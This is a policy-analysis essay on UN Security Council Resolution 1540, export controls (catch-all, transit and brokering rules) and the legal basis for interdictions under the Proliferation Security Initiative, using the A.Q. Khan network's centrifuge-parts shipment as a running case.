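In the last line of the preamble before the reference to Chapter VII, the Council is "determined to facilitate henceforth an effective response" to threats of proliferation. Akram took this to mean that nothing in the resolution was retroactive, but the line is only about when the Council's response will begin. A preamble also does not create legal duties, though lawyers use it to interpret the paragraphs that do.

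Even so, Akram's conclusion is probably correct. The binding paragraphs list the laws and controls that states "shall" adopt, which is naturally read as a duty for the future. They do not require a government to punish a sale made in 1997, so Pakistan's pardon of Khan in February 2004 did not breach the resolution.

The protection has limits, though. A state could still prosecute old deals under its own laws, as several did. Anything members of the network did after April 2004 with the parts and designs they still held would be a new event. The duty to account for and secure related materials has no exception for items acquired earlier.

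### What happens to a state that falls short?

The resolution sets no penalty for a state that does not comply. Paragraph 3(d) requires states to penalize exporters who break national law, but the only follow-up on states themselves is in paragraph 11, where the Council says it intends to monitor implementation closely and take any "further decisions which may be required".

The resolution deliberately omits any authorisation to use force. Pakistan had warned in the open debate that Chapter VII, together with the preamble's phrase "to combat by all means", might justify coercion or even force. Britain answered that the text was "not about coercion or enforcement" and that any enforcement action would need a new Council decision. The United States gave a similar assurance. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst agree with this reading. The Council normally authorises force explicitly, often by permitting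 states to use "all necessary means", and the resolution contains no such language. A state that attacked another for having weak export controls would have to claim self-defence, which requires an actual or imminent attack.

The Committee can therefore do little about an uncooperative government except report it to the Council, which may embarrass that government. Any further step needs nine Council votes and no veto, so the five permanent members can shield themselves and their allies. After the vote, Akram said that the Council could not enforce disarmament obligations against the five members that had both nuclear weapons and a veto.

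### Could 15 states make law for everyone?

The strongest opposition was to how the Council made these rules. States normally make general rules by treaty, which binds only those that join. Under Chapter VII, the Council had almost always dealt with a particular country, war or event. With Resolution 1540, it imposed sweeping general duties on all states for only the second time since 1945, after Resolution 1373 on terrorism in 2001. Unlike Resolution 1373, which came within weeks of a specific attack, Resolution 1540 was a response to something that might happen.

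Akram told the Council that it "cannot legislate for the world" and was not a representative body. India, which had no seat that year, objected to the Council both defining the rules and checking whether others obeyed them. "But who will monitor the monitors?" its representative asked. Several governments wanted to negotiate a treaty. Algeria voted for the resolution but said that the Council was acting "on an exceptional basis", and Brazil saw no need to put the whole text under Chapter VII. When the Council discussed the resolution again in February 2007, Indonesia was still uneasy about the Council's legislative role and Cuba objected to the resolution's "deliberately ambiguous provisions", according to Ray Acheson of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

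Some lawyers object that the Council exceeded its powers because Chapter VII allows it to act only on a specific situation. Ahlström replies that this limit comes from the Council's past practice, not from the wording of Article 39. Article 41's list of measures that the Council may order is not exhaustive, so it does not exclude general rules. He also cites the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which upheld the Council's power to create it. This precedent seems weak to me because, as Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst note, the Council set up that tribunal in response to a particular conflict.

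Ahlström mentions, but does not pursue, a different legal argument that the Charter lets the Council make only recommendations about the general regulation of armaments. The International Court of Justice has likewise said that states are bound only by limits on their weapons that they have accepted. This objection would be serious if the resolution restricted national arsenals, but it has limited force because the resolution mainly restricts private actors and trade, and Pakistan kept its weapons and its programme.

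No court has clear authority to decide whether the resolution is lawful. Article 25 obliges states to carry out Council decisions "in accordance with the present Charter", and lawyers disagree about whether that phrase lets a government refuse a decision it thinks unlawful. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that states must treat the resolution as valid unless a court such as the International Court of Justice rules otherwise.

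The sponsors' main political reply was that the law had a gap. France, Romania and the Philippines made this argument, and Algeria accepted it. The gap was real, but its size varied by weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention already required its members to pass criminal laws that applied to individuals, and the Biological Weapons Convention had a less detailed rule of the same kind. The NPT had no equivalent for nuclear weapons, and none of the three treaties bound countries outside it. The case for a new rule was therefore strongest for nuclear weapons and for missiles, which the treaties covered poorly. The gap does not show that the Council itself had to write the rule, except in so far as a treaty would have taken years.

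The sponsors also pointed to the unanimous vote and their consultations. More than 30 governments from outside the Council spoke in the open debate, an unusual step for a draft resolution. Spain, one of the sponsors, said the Council was "legislating for the entire international community" and welcomed the consensus for that reason. But the vote shows the agreement of only 15 of the UN's 191 members. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, who are fairly sympathetic to the resolution, concede that the open debate led to very few amendments and that the real negotiations took place in private.

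The third reply was that states could choose their own means. Paragraph 2 requires them to legislate "in accordance with their national procedures", and Germany said that the Council was setting goals while each state would write the concrete rules. This reply is the most convincing of the three, because it leaves a parliament real choices about offences, penalties and licensing. But the vague standard of "appropriate effective" measures, which made the resolution easier for doubtful governments to accept, also left them room to do very little.

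Ahlström and the two Chatham House lawyers propose much the same test, which is whether states in fact treat the resolution as binding and carry it out. Ahlström applies it cautiously, because a country that never submits a report may reject the Council's authority, or may just have a small foreign ministry and no fear of a penalty.

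## How do catch-all and transshipment controls work?

A control list has to describe goods precisely. The European Union's list, for example, covers aluminium alloy if the metal is capable of a tensile strength of at least 460 megapascals and comes as tubes or solid cylinders more than 75 millimetres across. Such tubes can be made into centrifuge rotors. The entry does not cover flat plate of the same alloy or a tube of slightly weaker metal. A buyer who has read it can order the plate and pay a workshop in another country to shape it.

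The officials who write the control lists include the words "capable of" because a buyer might otherwise order soft metal and harden it later. But each correction of this kind blocks only one workaround. Governments also can't keep lowering the thresholds, because ordinary manufacturers buy the goods just below them. The lists are public, and the suppliers' groups change them by consensus, so a procurement agent can usually adapt faster than the groups can revise them. Heupel notes that until 1991 Iraq used several hidden channels to import mainly dual-use goods for its nuclear weapons programme.

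### A licence that depends on the use

A catch-all control requires a licence for an unlisted item because of what the buyer may do with it. Article 4 of EU Regulation 2021/821, in force since September 2021, is a typical current version. It applies to any unlisted dual-use goods, software or technology that "are or may be intended, in their entirety or in part" for use in connection with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles that can deliver them. The connection can be quite loose, since the article covers maintenance and storage as well as development and production. A pump or a batch of seals could qualify. (The article also covers some military uses, mainly in countries under an arms embargo.)

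The exporter's duties depend on how much it knows. If the authorities have told it that the goods are or may be for such a use, it needs a licence. If it is aware of the use without being told, it must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. If it only has "grounds for suspecting" the use, the regulation lets each member state decide whether a licence is necessary, so a German and an Italian exporter with the same suspicion may have different duties.

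American law relies more directly on the exporter's knowledge. Under Part 744 of the US export regulations, an exporter needs a licence for almost any item it knows will be used in nuclear explosive activities (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Control Policy*, 2024). Knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" as well as certainty, and a company that deliberately avoids the facts can count as knowing them. The Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, also publishes a list of warning signs, such as a customer who won't discuss the end use, a product that doesn't suit the buyer's business, or a freight company named as the final destination.

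The official warning is probably the most useful of these triggers against a network like Khan's. If an intelligence service had told Malaysia in early 2003 what SCOPE was making, Malaysian officials could have asked the company to stop, but they had no export law that let them order it to. Under a catch-all control, they could have sent SCOPE a notice, and any later shipment without a licence would have been an offence. They would not have had to prove that the parts were for centrifuges, because "may be intended" is a low standard.

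But the warning is useful only if somebody has already discovered the plan, because a catch-all control does not itself find suspicious cargo. The other triggers rely on the exporter to notice something wrong, and SCOPE's staff apparently did not.

### Where the rule came from

Some governments had catch-all controls long before Resolution 1540 was adopted in 2004, and the WTO describes the resolution as prescribing no specific trade-related measures. The United States expanded its controls on unlisted goods through the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, announced in December 1990, shortly before the Gulf War. Germany introduced its own catch-all controls at about the same time, after revelations that German companies had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. According to the European Commission (1998), EU controls on dual-use goods were purely national until a measure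 of 19 December 1994. The regulation adopted that month already had a catch-all article much like the present one.

The international suppliers' groups adopted catch-all provisions later. The Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological goods, added one to its guidelines in 2002, and the Missile Technology Control Regime did so in 2003. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was last, in May 2004, about a month after the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. Heupel counts this among the efforts that governments stepped up after the Khan network was exposed. The Khan case probably contributed to the Group's decision, since it involved the kind of unlisted components that a catch-all rule covers, but the Group was also catching up with the other two. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and each member has to put the rule into its own law.

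The 1540 Committee has since treated catch-all controls as part of a proper export control system, and they have a separate line in its implementation matrix, the table it keeps of each state's laws. In September 2025 the Committee adopted its first voluntary technical reference guide, on export controls, almost three years after the Council had encouraged it to write such guides. According to a statement by the Committee's chair (2025), the guide deals with paragraph 3(d) of the resolution, and its subjects include legislation, licensing and control lists. He did not mention catch-all, transit or transshipment controls. The subjects he named are the ones a government without any export law needs first, but they would be much less help to port officials who already have a law and want to know which containers to stop.

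### Transit, brokers and end users

Trade law distinguishes several ways for goods to pass through a country. Cargo in transit stays on the same ship or truck, while transshipped cargo moves to another one. Re-exported goods formally enter the country or one of its free zones and leave again as a new export. These differences affect who is responsible. A re-exporter has to file an export declaration and can apply for a licence, but cargo in transit may have no owner or seller in the country, only a shipping agent with a one-line description of it.

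Most governments are therefore cautious about requiring licences for all transit, and international trade law protects freedom of transit, with exceptions for security. Article 7 of the EU regulation lets member states prohibit the transit of listed goods from outside the EU if the goods are or may be intended for a weapons programme, and member states may extend this power to unlisted goods. Before deciding, officials can require a licence for the particular shipment. As with the catch-all warning, someone first has to tell officials which shipment to look at.

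Resolution 1540 had some influence on EU export controls. In the preamble to *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), the predecessor of the present law, the Council of the European Union cited the resolution as requiring every state to "establish transit and brokering controls". The previous EU regulation, from 2000, covered neither transit nor brokering.

Brokering rules deal with go-betweens such as Tahir. Under the EU regulation, a broker working from the EU needs a licence to arrange a sale of listed goods between two non-EU countries if the authorities have warned that the goods may be intended for weapons. A broker who already knows of such a use must notify the authorities. The rule does not apply to a broker who moves to Dubai. The EU definition of a broker also leaves out people who provide only transport, finance or insurance, although paragraph 3(d) of Resolution 1540 asks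 for controls on financing and transport. American controls go further and forbid US citizens and companies anywhere in the world from knowingly supporting certain weapons programmes without a licence.

Brokering rules often come later than other export controls. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Report of Kazakhstan on the implementation of Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2019) lists a 2007 law with catch-all, transit and end-user controls, and a control list drawn from those of the suppliers' groups. Kazakhstan's brokering rules were still in draft twelve years after that law.

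End-user controls are meant to establish the final recipient of the goods. The buyer names the recipient in an end-user certificate and usually promises not to pass the goods on without permission. Officials can check the company's registration, ask an embassy to visit the address, or inspect the equipment after delivery. These checks can expose the false certificates and front companies that proliferation networks use, but only if officials carry them out. They also work badly when the buyer's own government wants the weapon, because its officials can sign a genuine certificate that states a false purpose.

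Intangible technology transfer is harder to supervise because there is no cargo. Under the EU regulation, emailing controlled technology abroad, giving someone abroad electronic access to it, or reading it out over the telephone counts as an export. Such controls usually exempt information already in the public domain and basic scientific research. Teaching can also be controlled. Guidance from RPI, an American engineering university, explains that "technical assistance" under US rules can include instruction, skills training and consulting. US law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

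Customs officers never see electronic transfers of technical information, so enforcement depends mainly on company records, audits and tips from insiders. This would have been a serious weakness against the Khan network, which by the end held much of its sensitive information in electronic form. Its members could have sent a centrifuge drawing from Dubai to a workshop anywhere in the world without shipping anything.

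### The limits of opening containers

Dubai's main port, Jebel Ali, handled about 15.5 million standard twenty-foot container units in 2024, or more than 40,000 a day. Randomly searching one in a hundred would take over 400 searches a day and still miss any particular container 99% of the time. In 2007 the US Congress passed a law requiring scans of every container bound for the United States by 2012, but successive administrations have postponed the requirement.

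More scanning would not have exposed the shipment in the Khan case. An X-ray of the containers on the BBC China would have shown metal components that matched the manifest. Radiation detectors would have found nothing, because unused centrifuge parts contain no nuclear material. Kazakhstan reported stationary radiation monitors at 33 of 58 checkpoints on its borders with Russia and Kyrgyzstan. These are a sensible precaution against smuggled uranium, but they would not detect a shipment like SCOPE's.

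Customs services select containers for inspection by risk. Their computers compare each declaration with profiles of suspicious goods, companies and routes, and officers review the matches. Kazakhstan has put such profiles into its electronic customs system, by category of weapons-related material. This method is much cheaper than mass inspection, but it relies on the declaration being accurate. It is also limited by customs tariff codes, which governments designed for charging duty. One code for machine parts can cover thousands of harmless products and a few controlled ones, so an officer can rarely tell from the code alone that a licence is necessary.

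### What the network's hubs did

Singapore played a smaller part in the network than Malaysia or Dubai. According to the Malaysian police report, SCOPE bought its aluminium from a metal company in Singapore. All three places now have laws that cover much of what the network did.

| Place | Law | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002, in force from January 2003 | Permits for exports, some transit and transshipment, brokering and electronic transfers of technology; a catch-all for suspected weapons uses |
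| United Arab Emirates | Federal Law No. 13 of 2007, replaced by a federal decree-law in 2021 | Licences for exports and re-exports of listed goods; the 2021 law also covers transit, transshipment, brokering and unlisted goods |
| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act 2010, in force from 2011 | Permits for exports, transit and transshipment; rules for brokers; a catch-all; controls on technology as well as goods |

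Singapore's parliament passed the country's law in 2002, before the network was exposed and before Resolution 1540, so it was not a response to either. The law took effect a few weeks after SCOPE's first consignment left Malaysia. Even if it had been in force earlier, it would probably not have stopped the aluminium unless the supplier had known or suspected what the metal was for. Singapore widened its control list from January 2008 to match those of the main suppliers' groups.

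The other two governments took longer. The Emirates passed their law in August 2007, more than three years after the resolution. Six months earlier, the US Commerce Department had proposed stricter licensing for countries through which traders often diverted goods, and many people expected the Emirates to be on the list. Malaysia's parliament approved its act in April 2010, shortly before the prime minister went to a nuclear security summit in Washington. The resolution already required such laws, but the timing suggests that American pressure, or at least American attention, strongly influenced when they passed.

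In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry used the country's catch-all to require permits, with 30 days' notice, for exports and transshipments of advanced American AI chips while it considered whether to add them to the control list. A catch-all is useful partly because it lets a government act at once on goods that its list does not yet cover.

Officials at a forum in Manila in March 2026 said that licensing procedures and control lists were no longer enough to judge a trade control system by, according to the *1540er* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. They gave equal weight to how early the system identifies risks and how thoroughly companies follow their own procedures.

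### The same consignment today

Suppose SCOPE received Tahir's order today, with the same story about the oil and gas industry and Libya again as the secret customer. If the parts were specially designed for centrifuges, many of them would be on Malaysia's control list, and SCOPE would need a permit to export them even if it did not know their purpose. But exporters normally classify their own goods, so a company that believes it is making oil and gas parts may not apply for a permit, and then no licensing officer looks at the order. If SCOPE did apply, the officer would need the drawings and a specialist who could recognise a centrifuge part, and the Malaysian specialists who saw photographs in the original case could not recognise one.

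The catch-all gives officials a second chance to stop the export at the factory. If they had intelligence about the order, they could warn SCOPE. Without a warning, the control would depend on whether SCOPE had reason to suspect a weapons use. A customer who removes the drawings and wants everything delivered to a trading firm in Dubai ought to raise suspicion. But manufacturers often make parts to a client's confidential design, and Dubai is a normal destination for oil equipment, so a prosecutor would probably struggle to prove more than carelessness.

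Customs officers at the Malaysian port would see an ordinary factory sending machine parts to Dubai, and nothing in the papers would mention Libya. To stop the shipment, they would need to know that the Dubai buyer was a front or that the description of the goods was wrong. Unless their computer system already held a warning about one of the companies, the containers would very likely leave.

A re-exporter in Dubai, where the network relabelled the containers, would today need a permit for listed goods, and the federal decree-law of 2021 would let the authorities control unlisted goods as well. Federal criminal law also applies in the free zones. An official would benefit most from knowing that the "used machinery" going to Libya was the new machine parts that had arrived from Malaysia. Customs could find this out by matching the weights and container numbers of incoming and outgoing cargo,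 but traders could make that difficult by repacking the goods, splitting them into smaller lots or mixing them with real second-hand machinery.

Tahir would be easier to prosecute now than in 2003. Emirati law now covers brokering, so he could face charges in Dubai even for parts shipped directly from Malaysia to Libya. The authorities would have to prove that he knew what the parts were for, probably from his messages and bank records. But he could move to a country with no brokering law.

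The German owner of the BBC China would not count as a broker under EU law if it only carried the cargo. Its staff would have no reason to doubt the manifest without a specific warning. Once the ship reached Taranto, Italian officials could use the EU's transit power to hold listed goods, or unlisted ones if Italian law extended the power that far. But the ship went there only because the authorities had it diverted. On a direct voyage to Libya, the cargo would never have entered an EU port, and the last customs officers to see it would have worked for the Libyan government, which was buying it.

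Of these places, the factory seems to offer the best chance of stopping the shipment, because the people there have the drawings and have dealt with the customer. A best-practice guide from the OSCE, a European security organisation, likewise calls effective controls in states of origin "of utmost significance". But the network could choose another country. UNODA reports that only six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the South-East Asian regional group, have passed export-control legislation, so someone in Tahir's position today might find a workshop in one of the other five.

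### Objections from exporters

Exporters complain about the cost of these controls. A company that waits weeks for a decision may lose the sale to a competitor whose government does not review such exports, and a customer whose order was once blocked may not come back. Companies also have to check their customers to find out whether a catch-all applies, even if the answer is nearly always no. The usual reply is that few shipments need a licence. When the US Bureau of Export Administration (1995) proposed rewriting its rules, it noted that only a small percentage of American exports required an application, but that figure is old and does not include the expense of checking customers.

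Large firms can handle this more easily. DHL told UN officials in March 2026 that it screens shipments, customers and vendors, including against UN, American and EU sanctions lists, under policies its head office sets for every division. A manufacturer as small as SCOPE can buy screening software, but sanctions lists contain only names governments have already identified, so a new front company in Dubai would not be on them.

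Competition from less strict countries is a better argument for making the controls universal than for abandoning them. If every state had the same rule, no country's exporters would gain sales from looser controls. Resolution 1540 was supposed to bring national rules closer together, but it requires only "appropriate effective" measures, so the rules still differ widely. Even within the EU, exporters do not all have the same duties, because the rule on suspicion is optional.

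The complaint about vagueness is more serious, because a mistake can be a crime. An engineer who sells pumps may not know what a centrifuge plant needs, and the phrase "may be intended, in part" could describe many pumps. A rule based on knowledge can also tempt a company to ask fewer questions, since an answer might oblige it to report the sale. The American definition of knowledge partly addresses this by including deliberate ignorance. The published warning signs also help, though several, such as a customer's reluctance to discuss its plans, are common in honest business.

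Some vagueness in catch-all controls is unavoidable. If a government specified exactly which unlisted goods needed a licence, it would create another list, and buyers could again order goods that were not on it. A better remedy is to let exporters refer the decision to officials. The EU does this by requiring a company that is aware its goods are intended for weapons use to notify the authorities and wait for their decision. This protects a cautious exporter only if the authorities reply quickly, and it does not stop an exporter who knows about the intended use and fails to report it.

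*The Strategic Goods Control Bill, 2026* (Mzalendo, 2026), a Kenyan bill published by a group that follows parliament, would bar the recovery of costs or damages arising from a seizure. Inspectors could then act on suspicion without fear of a lawsuit, but a trader whose goods turned out to be harmless would bear the loss.

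## How does an interdiction under the Proliferation Security Initiative work, and what makes it lawful?

Catch-all and transshipment controls work best when someone tells officials which shipment to inspect. Under the Proliferation Security Initiative, governments mainly give one another such warnings and prepare to act on them in time. The initiative creates no new legal powers, so anything a government does under it, such as opening a container or boarding a ship, must already be lawful under its own legislation and international law.

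### Membership and organisation

The Initiative rests on the Statement of Interdiction Principles, which eleven governments agreed in Paris on 4 September 2003. The Statement is not a treaty, and a government joins by publicly endorsing it, without having to show that it has the laws or equipment to carry it out. *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (Dunne 2013), a SIPRI study by a former head of counter-proliferation policy at British customs, reports that some governments hesitated to join because they thought they lacked the capacity, although the Statement calls only for measures that states are "able and willing to take".

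The Initiative has no secretariat or budget of its own. An Operational Experts Group, which had 21 member states in 2018, does the planning. Its delegations include military, law enforcement, intelligence, legal and diplomatic officials, who compare their experience of real cases and arrange exercises. The group works by consensus, and the country that hosts a meeting usually chairs it. In 2009 President Barack Obama called for the Initiative to become a "durable" international institution. The only result Dunne could find was that the United States had become a "focal point" that tracks schedules and passes on information.

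The number of endorsing states grew from 11 in 2003 to 102 in April 2013 and 116 in November 2024, and was still 116 in June 2026. Much of the recent growth came from Africa, where the number rose from six in 2018 to fifteen. Russia joined in May 2004 and belonged to the experts group in 2018, but the Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) omits it without explanation.

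The number of supporters does not show how much each state does. In *Putting PSI into Perspective*, Cirincione and Williams (2005) counted only 21 active participants among the more than 60 states that then supported the Initiative. They thought the other supporters, like states that ignored the Initiative, had no responsibilities under it.

### What endorsing states promise

The Statement, which the Proliferation Security Initiative (2018) publishes on its website, contains four principles. Governments commit themselves to interdict shipments of weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems and related materials, either alone or with others. They promise to exchange information quickly, protect one another's secrets and set aside resources for interdiction. They also agree to strengthen their national laws and, where necessary, international law. The fourth principle lists six specific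 actions:

- Not to carry such cargoes, and not to let anyone under their jurisdiction carry them.
- To board and search suspect ships that fly their own flag, in their own waters or on the high seas, and to seize any such cargo.
- To "seriously consider" letting other states board and search those ships and seize such cargo.
- To stop or search suspect ships in their own coastal waters, and to set conditions, such as a search, on suspect ships that enter or leave their ports.
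- To make suspect aircraft in their airspace land for inspection, or to refuse them passage in advance.
- To inspect suspect cargo at ports and airports that traffickers use for transshipment, and to seize what they find.

Each of these commitments applies only as far as a government's "national legal authorities permit" and international law allows. The third is the weakest, since a government can consider a request seriously and still refuse it. It is also the most important one on the high seas, where a foreign navy usually needs the flag state's permission to board.

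The Statement is broader than Resolution 1540 in one respect. It covers shipments to and from "states and non-state actors of proliferation concern", which plainly includes a sale to the Libyan government. The resolution covers such sales only through the duty it places on states to control exports. But the Statement lets "the PSI participants involved" decide which states and companies are of concern.

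### From a tip to a seizure

Participants keep most operations secret, so Dunne explains the steps through hypothetical cases. In one, a government learns that a container of weapons-related goods will soon pass through another country's port. It sends that country a request, usually with information about the people or companies behind the shipment. Endorsing states are supposed to name a contact for such requests, but most use their existing intelligence, diplomatic or police channels. The receiving government must assess the information, find a legal basis for acting and get officers to the right quay before the ship leaves. A 2007 handbook helps governments work out their procedures beforehand.

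The Statement requires that a ship or aircraft be "reasonably suspected" of carrying such a cargo, but does not define the phrase. In some countries the authorities will act only on evidence of an offence, which is a much higher standard. In others they must pay the costs if the goods turn out to be legal, and Dunne thinks this has made officials reluctant to look for suspect cargo.

Officials then look for any rule the shipment may have broken. The Congressional Research Service reports that many people call this the "broken tail-light scenario", after the police officer who stops a car for a faulty light because he suspects something worse. A missing permit or a false customs declaration may be enough to hold a container while specialists examine its contents.

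Inspection is much easier if the port is unloading the container anyway. Transshipped cargo waits on the quay or in a warehouse for its next ship, and customs officers usually have wider powers over it. Cargo in transit stays on board, so officers have to identify the container from the ship's papers and have it unloaded during a short stop. The officials at Taranto needed the container numbers because the BBC China's manifest would not have been enough to identify the containers.

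A search at sea is harder still. Dunne doubts that a boarding party could reach and open one container in a loaded stack. A government that wants the cargo searched will therefore nearly always prefer to ask the ship's owner to divert to a friendly port, as the German owner of the BBC China agreed to do. Few flag states have the legal power to order a diversion, and fewer can enforce one. In practice, governments ask the flag state for permission to board and ask the owner to divert.

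In Dunne's scenario for a ship stopped at sea, the port state tries to return the seized goods to the country they came from, because the most likely offence is a breach of that country's export law. The ship and crew normally continue their voyage unless there are signs that the shipper was involved. Returning the goods makes sense when a private company has deceived its government, as may have happened with SCOPE in Malaysia, but it would be a poor solution if the exporting government had approved the sale.

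### Exercises and recent activity

Participants practise these steps in exercises ranging from tabletop discussions to operations with ships and aircraft. They had held 13 by the end of 2004, seven of them on stopping ships at sea (Ahlström 2005, *The Proliferation Security Initiative*). The US Navy led three of the four live exercises in 2012. Dunne thinks this emphasis on navies was a mistake, because most interdictions take place in port and depend on customs officers. He preferred a March 2012 exercise in Dubai, in which officials from the Gulf states worked through the case of a single container in port, with no military involvement.

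More recent exercises have mixed the two approaches. In December 2025, experts from 26 countries met in Tokyo for Pacific Shield 25, the eleventh exercise in an Asia-Pacific series, according to the *APER Joint Statement* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Ships and personnel from Japan, Australia, South Korea and the United States trained off the Boso Peninsula, while the Japanese coast guard, customs service and police practised in Tokyo Bay. New Zealand announced that it would host the next exercise in 2026.

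In June 2026 the United States and Norway brought together more than sixty officials from 13 countries in Oslo. INSS's *NDU Facilitates Counterproliferation Tabletop Exercise During Nordic-Baltic PSI Engagement in Norway* (2026), a notice from a research institute at the US National Defense University, describes a one-day tabletop exercise, a demonstration at a port and discussions of what to do with seized cargo. This programme was much closer to what Dunne had recommended.

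The Initiative has also taken up methods of trafficking that involve no suspicious cargo. *PSI Celebrates 20 Years* (Davenport, 2023) reports that the seventy countries at its twentieth-anniversary meeting in Jeju, South Korea, in 2023 promised to address cryptocurrency payments and intangible technology transfer. The organisers of the Tokyo exercise repeated both concerns. Shared intelligence could help against these methods, but the six actions in the Statement all concern ships, aircraft, ports and physical cargo.

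### Ports and coastal waters

The law depends mainly on where the cargo is.

| Place | Who has authority | What a participant may do |
|---|---|---|
| Port | The port state | Search and seize under its own laws; set conditions on entry and exit |
| Territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles from the coast | The coastal state, subject to other states' right of innocent passage | Stop a ship on its way to or from a port; lawyers dispute whether it may stop one that is only passing through |
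| High seas | The flag state | Board with the flag state's consent, or if the ship has no nationality |
| National airspace | The state below | Refuse passage, or require the aircraft to land |
| International airspace | No state has territorial authority | Nothing; there is no legal basis for an interdiction |

A government has the most freedom to interdict cargo in its own ports. Baumgartner and Oliver write in *Conditions on Entry of Foreign-Flag Vessels* that international law presumes ports are open to all commercial ships, but that a state with an important interest at stake may close a port or set conditions on entry and exit. National law is usually the obstacle. Many countries can seize cargo in transit only if it breaches UN sanctions, and some have such weak laws on trade in sensitive goods that their officials either cannot act or act unlawfully.

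The territorial sea is more contentious. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, foreign ships may pass through it if their passage is "innocent", meaning it does not harm the coastal state's peace, good order or security. The convention lists 12 activities that make passage harmful, and carrying weapons of mass destruction is not one of them. Most states conclude they cannot board a ship merely for carrying them. Some believe a coastal state can pass laws allowing it to.

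Cirincione and Williams wrote that the Initiative appeared to violate the right of innocent passage. They noted that the right does not protect the slave trade, but that states have never condemned trade in nuclear equipment as universally. Their criticism applies more to some possible operations than to the Statement itself. A government that reads the convention strictly can endorse the Statement without promising to stop any ship in innocent passage, because it promises to act only as far as international law allows. But a participant that reads the convention more loosely could stop such a ship and say that it had complied with the Statement.

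### The high seas and the boarding agreements

Article 110 of the Law of the Sea convention lets a warship on the high seas board a foreign vessel without the flag state's permission in a few cases, including suspected piracy, slave trading or lack of nationality. The rule of hot pursuit lets a coastal state chase a ship out to sea after an offence in its own waters. The National Academies count both among the convention's "limited rules" on maritime security. Neither rule lists nuclear cargo as a ground for stopping a ship.

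A navy that suspects a foreign merchant ship must therefore ask the flag state for permission to board, and the answer may come too late. The United States has tried to solve this with ship-boarding agreements, bilateral treaties that set a procedure and a deadline in advance. According to the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the US Coast Guard has been negotiating similar maritime law-enforcement agreements since the 1980s, and more than 60 countries have one.

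The first boarding agreement under the Initiative was with Liberia, in February 2004, and covered more than 2,000 ships, according to the Taipei Times (2004). Panama and the Marshall Islands signed in the same year, Croatia, Cyprus and Belize in 2005, Malta and Mongolia in 2007, the Bahamas in 2008, and Antigua and Barbuda and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines in 2010. The first three signatories have the three largest registries by tonnage, which mattered because more than 70% of commercial ships are registered outside their owner's country. The BBC China flew the flag of Antigua and Barbuda, which did not sign until seven years after the ship was diverted to Taranto.

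The ship boarding agreements typically give the flag state two hours to refuse a boarding, according to the Congressional Research Service. The U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (2004) instead allows four hours from when the flag state acknowledges the request.

Under that agreement, an American officer who meets a suspect ship asks the Marshall Islands' maritime authorities to confirm its nationality and permit a search. The request should give the ship's name and position and the grounds for suspicion. The Marshall Islands can refuse, send its own officers, join the Americans in boarding or let them board alone. If it does not respond in time, the Americans may treat its silence as permission to check the ship's papers, question those on board and search the vessel. The arrangement is formally reciprocal, so the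 Marshall Islands police could ask to board an American merchant ship.

The agreement defines related materials by their purpose, as equipment or technology "of whatever nature or type" that is destined for use in such weapons. Like a catch-all control, this definition can therefore cover a centrifuge part that is on no control list. This avoids the dispute over which lists apply under Resolution 1540, but the officer still needs reasonable grounds to suspect that the part is destined for that use.

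Permission to search does not include permission to keep the cargo. If the Americans find evidence, the Marshall Islands can authorize them to detain the ship while they wait for instructions. The Marshall Islands has the first right to seize the goods and prosecute, but it may waive that right and let American law apply. The rule that treats silence as consent mentions only boarding, questioning and searching, so detention seems to need an actual reply.

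It is hard to tell how useful the agreements have been. Dunne found no public information on the number of boardings under them and no assessment of their effect. By 2013 no other member of the experts group had made such an agreement. The agreements may have worked mainly by making shipowners and registries more willing to cooperate, but that would be difficult to show.

### A wider treaty on shipping

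A 2005 protocol to the SUA Convention, a 1988 treaty on unlawful acts against shipping, put a similar boarding procedure into a treaty that any state could join. The protocol came into force in July 2010. Boarding still requires the flag state's consent, but members must cooperate "to the fullest extent possible" and answer requests quickly.

The protocol also requires its members to make it a crime to transport a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or equipment, materials, software or technology that contributes significantly to making or delivering one. For equipment, prosecutors have to show an intention that it will be used for this purpose. The crew of the BBC China would therefore probably have been safe from prosecution, but a middleman such as Tahir would have been at greater risk.

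Dunne noted in 2013 that not all members of the experts group had signed the protocol and that even fewer had ratified it. This was a poor record for governments that had promised to strengthen international law on interdiction.

### Aircraft

A state has complete sovereignty over the airspace above its land and territorial sea, and aircraft, unlike ships, have no right of innocent passage. The state can refuse permission to a suspect flight, or grant it on condition that the plane lands for inspection. Turkey let an Iranian cargo plane bound for Syria through on condition that it made a "technical stop" at Diyarbakir, where inspectors found small arms, ammunition and mortar shells. Dunne does not count this as a case for the Initiative because the weapons were conventional, but the method would be the same for cargo the Initiative covers.

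Forcing an aircraft down is the last resort. Under a 1984 amendment to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, an interception must not endanger the people on board. A pilot who ignores an order to land and leaves the country's airspace is beyond its legal reach.

### Powers that come from UN sanctions

UN sanctions on particular countries give governments a separate legal basis for inspections. The Security Council imposed such sanctions on North Korea in 2006 and widened them several times. They apply to every UN member, so China must carry out the binding parts even though it has never joined the Initiative. Under Resolution 1874 of 2009, a flag state that refuses to let another country inspect a suspect ship on the high seas must direct the ship to a suitable port for inspection. Participants in the Initiative often help enforce these resolutions, but their authority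 to do so comes from the Council.

The Council built up similar measures against Iran between 2006 and 2010. Resolution 1929 of June 2010 "calls upon" states to inspect cargo going to or from Iran when they have reasonable grounds to suspect it contains a banned item. Dunne describes this as a requirement, although the resolution's wording is weaker. On the high seas, states may ask to inspect a ship but need the flag state's consent.

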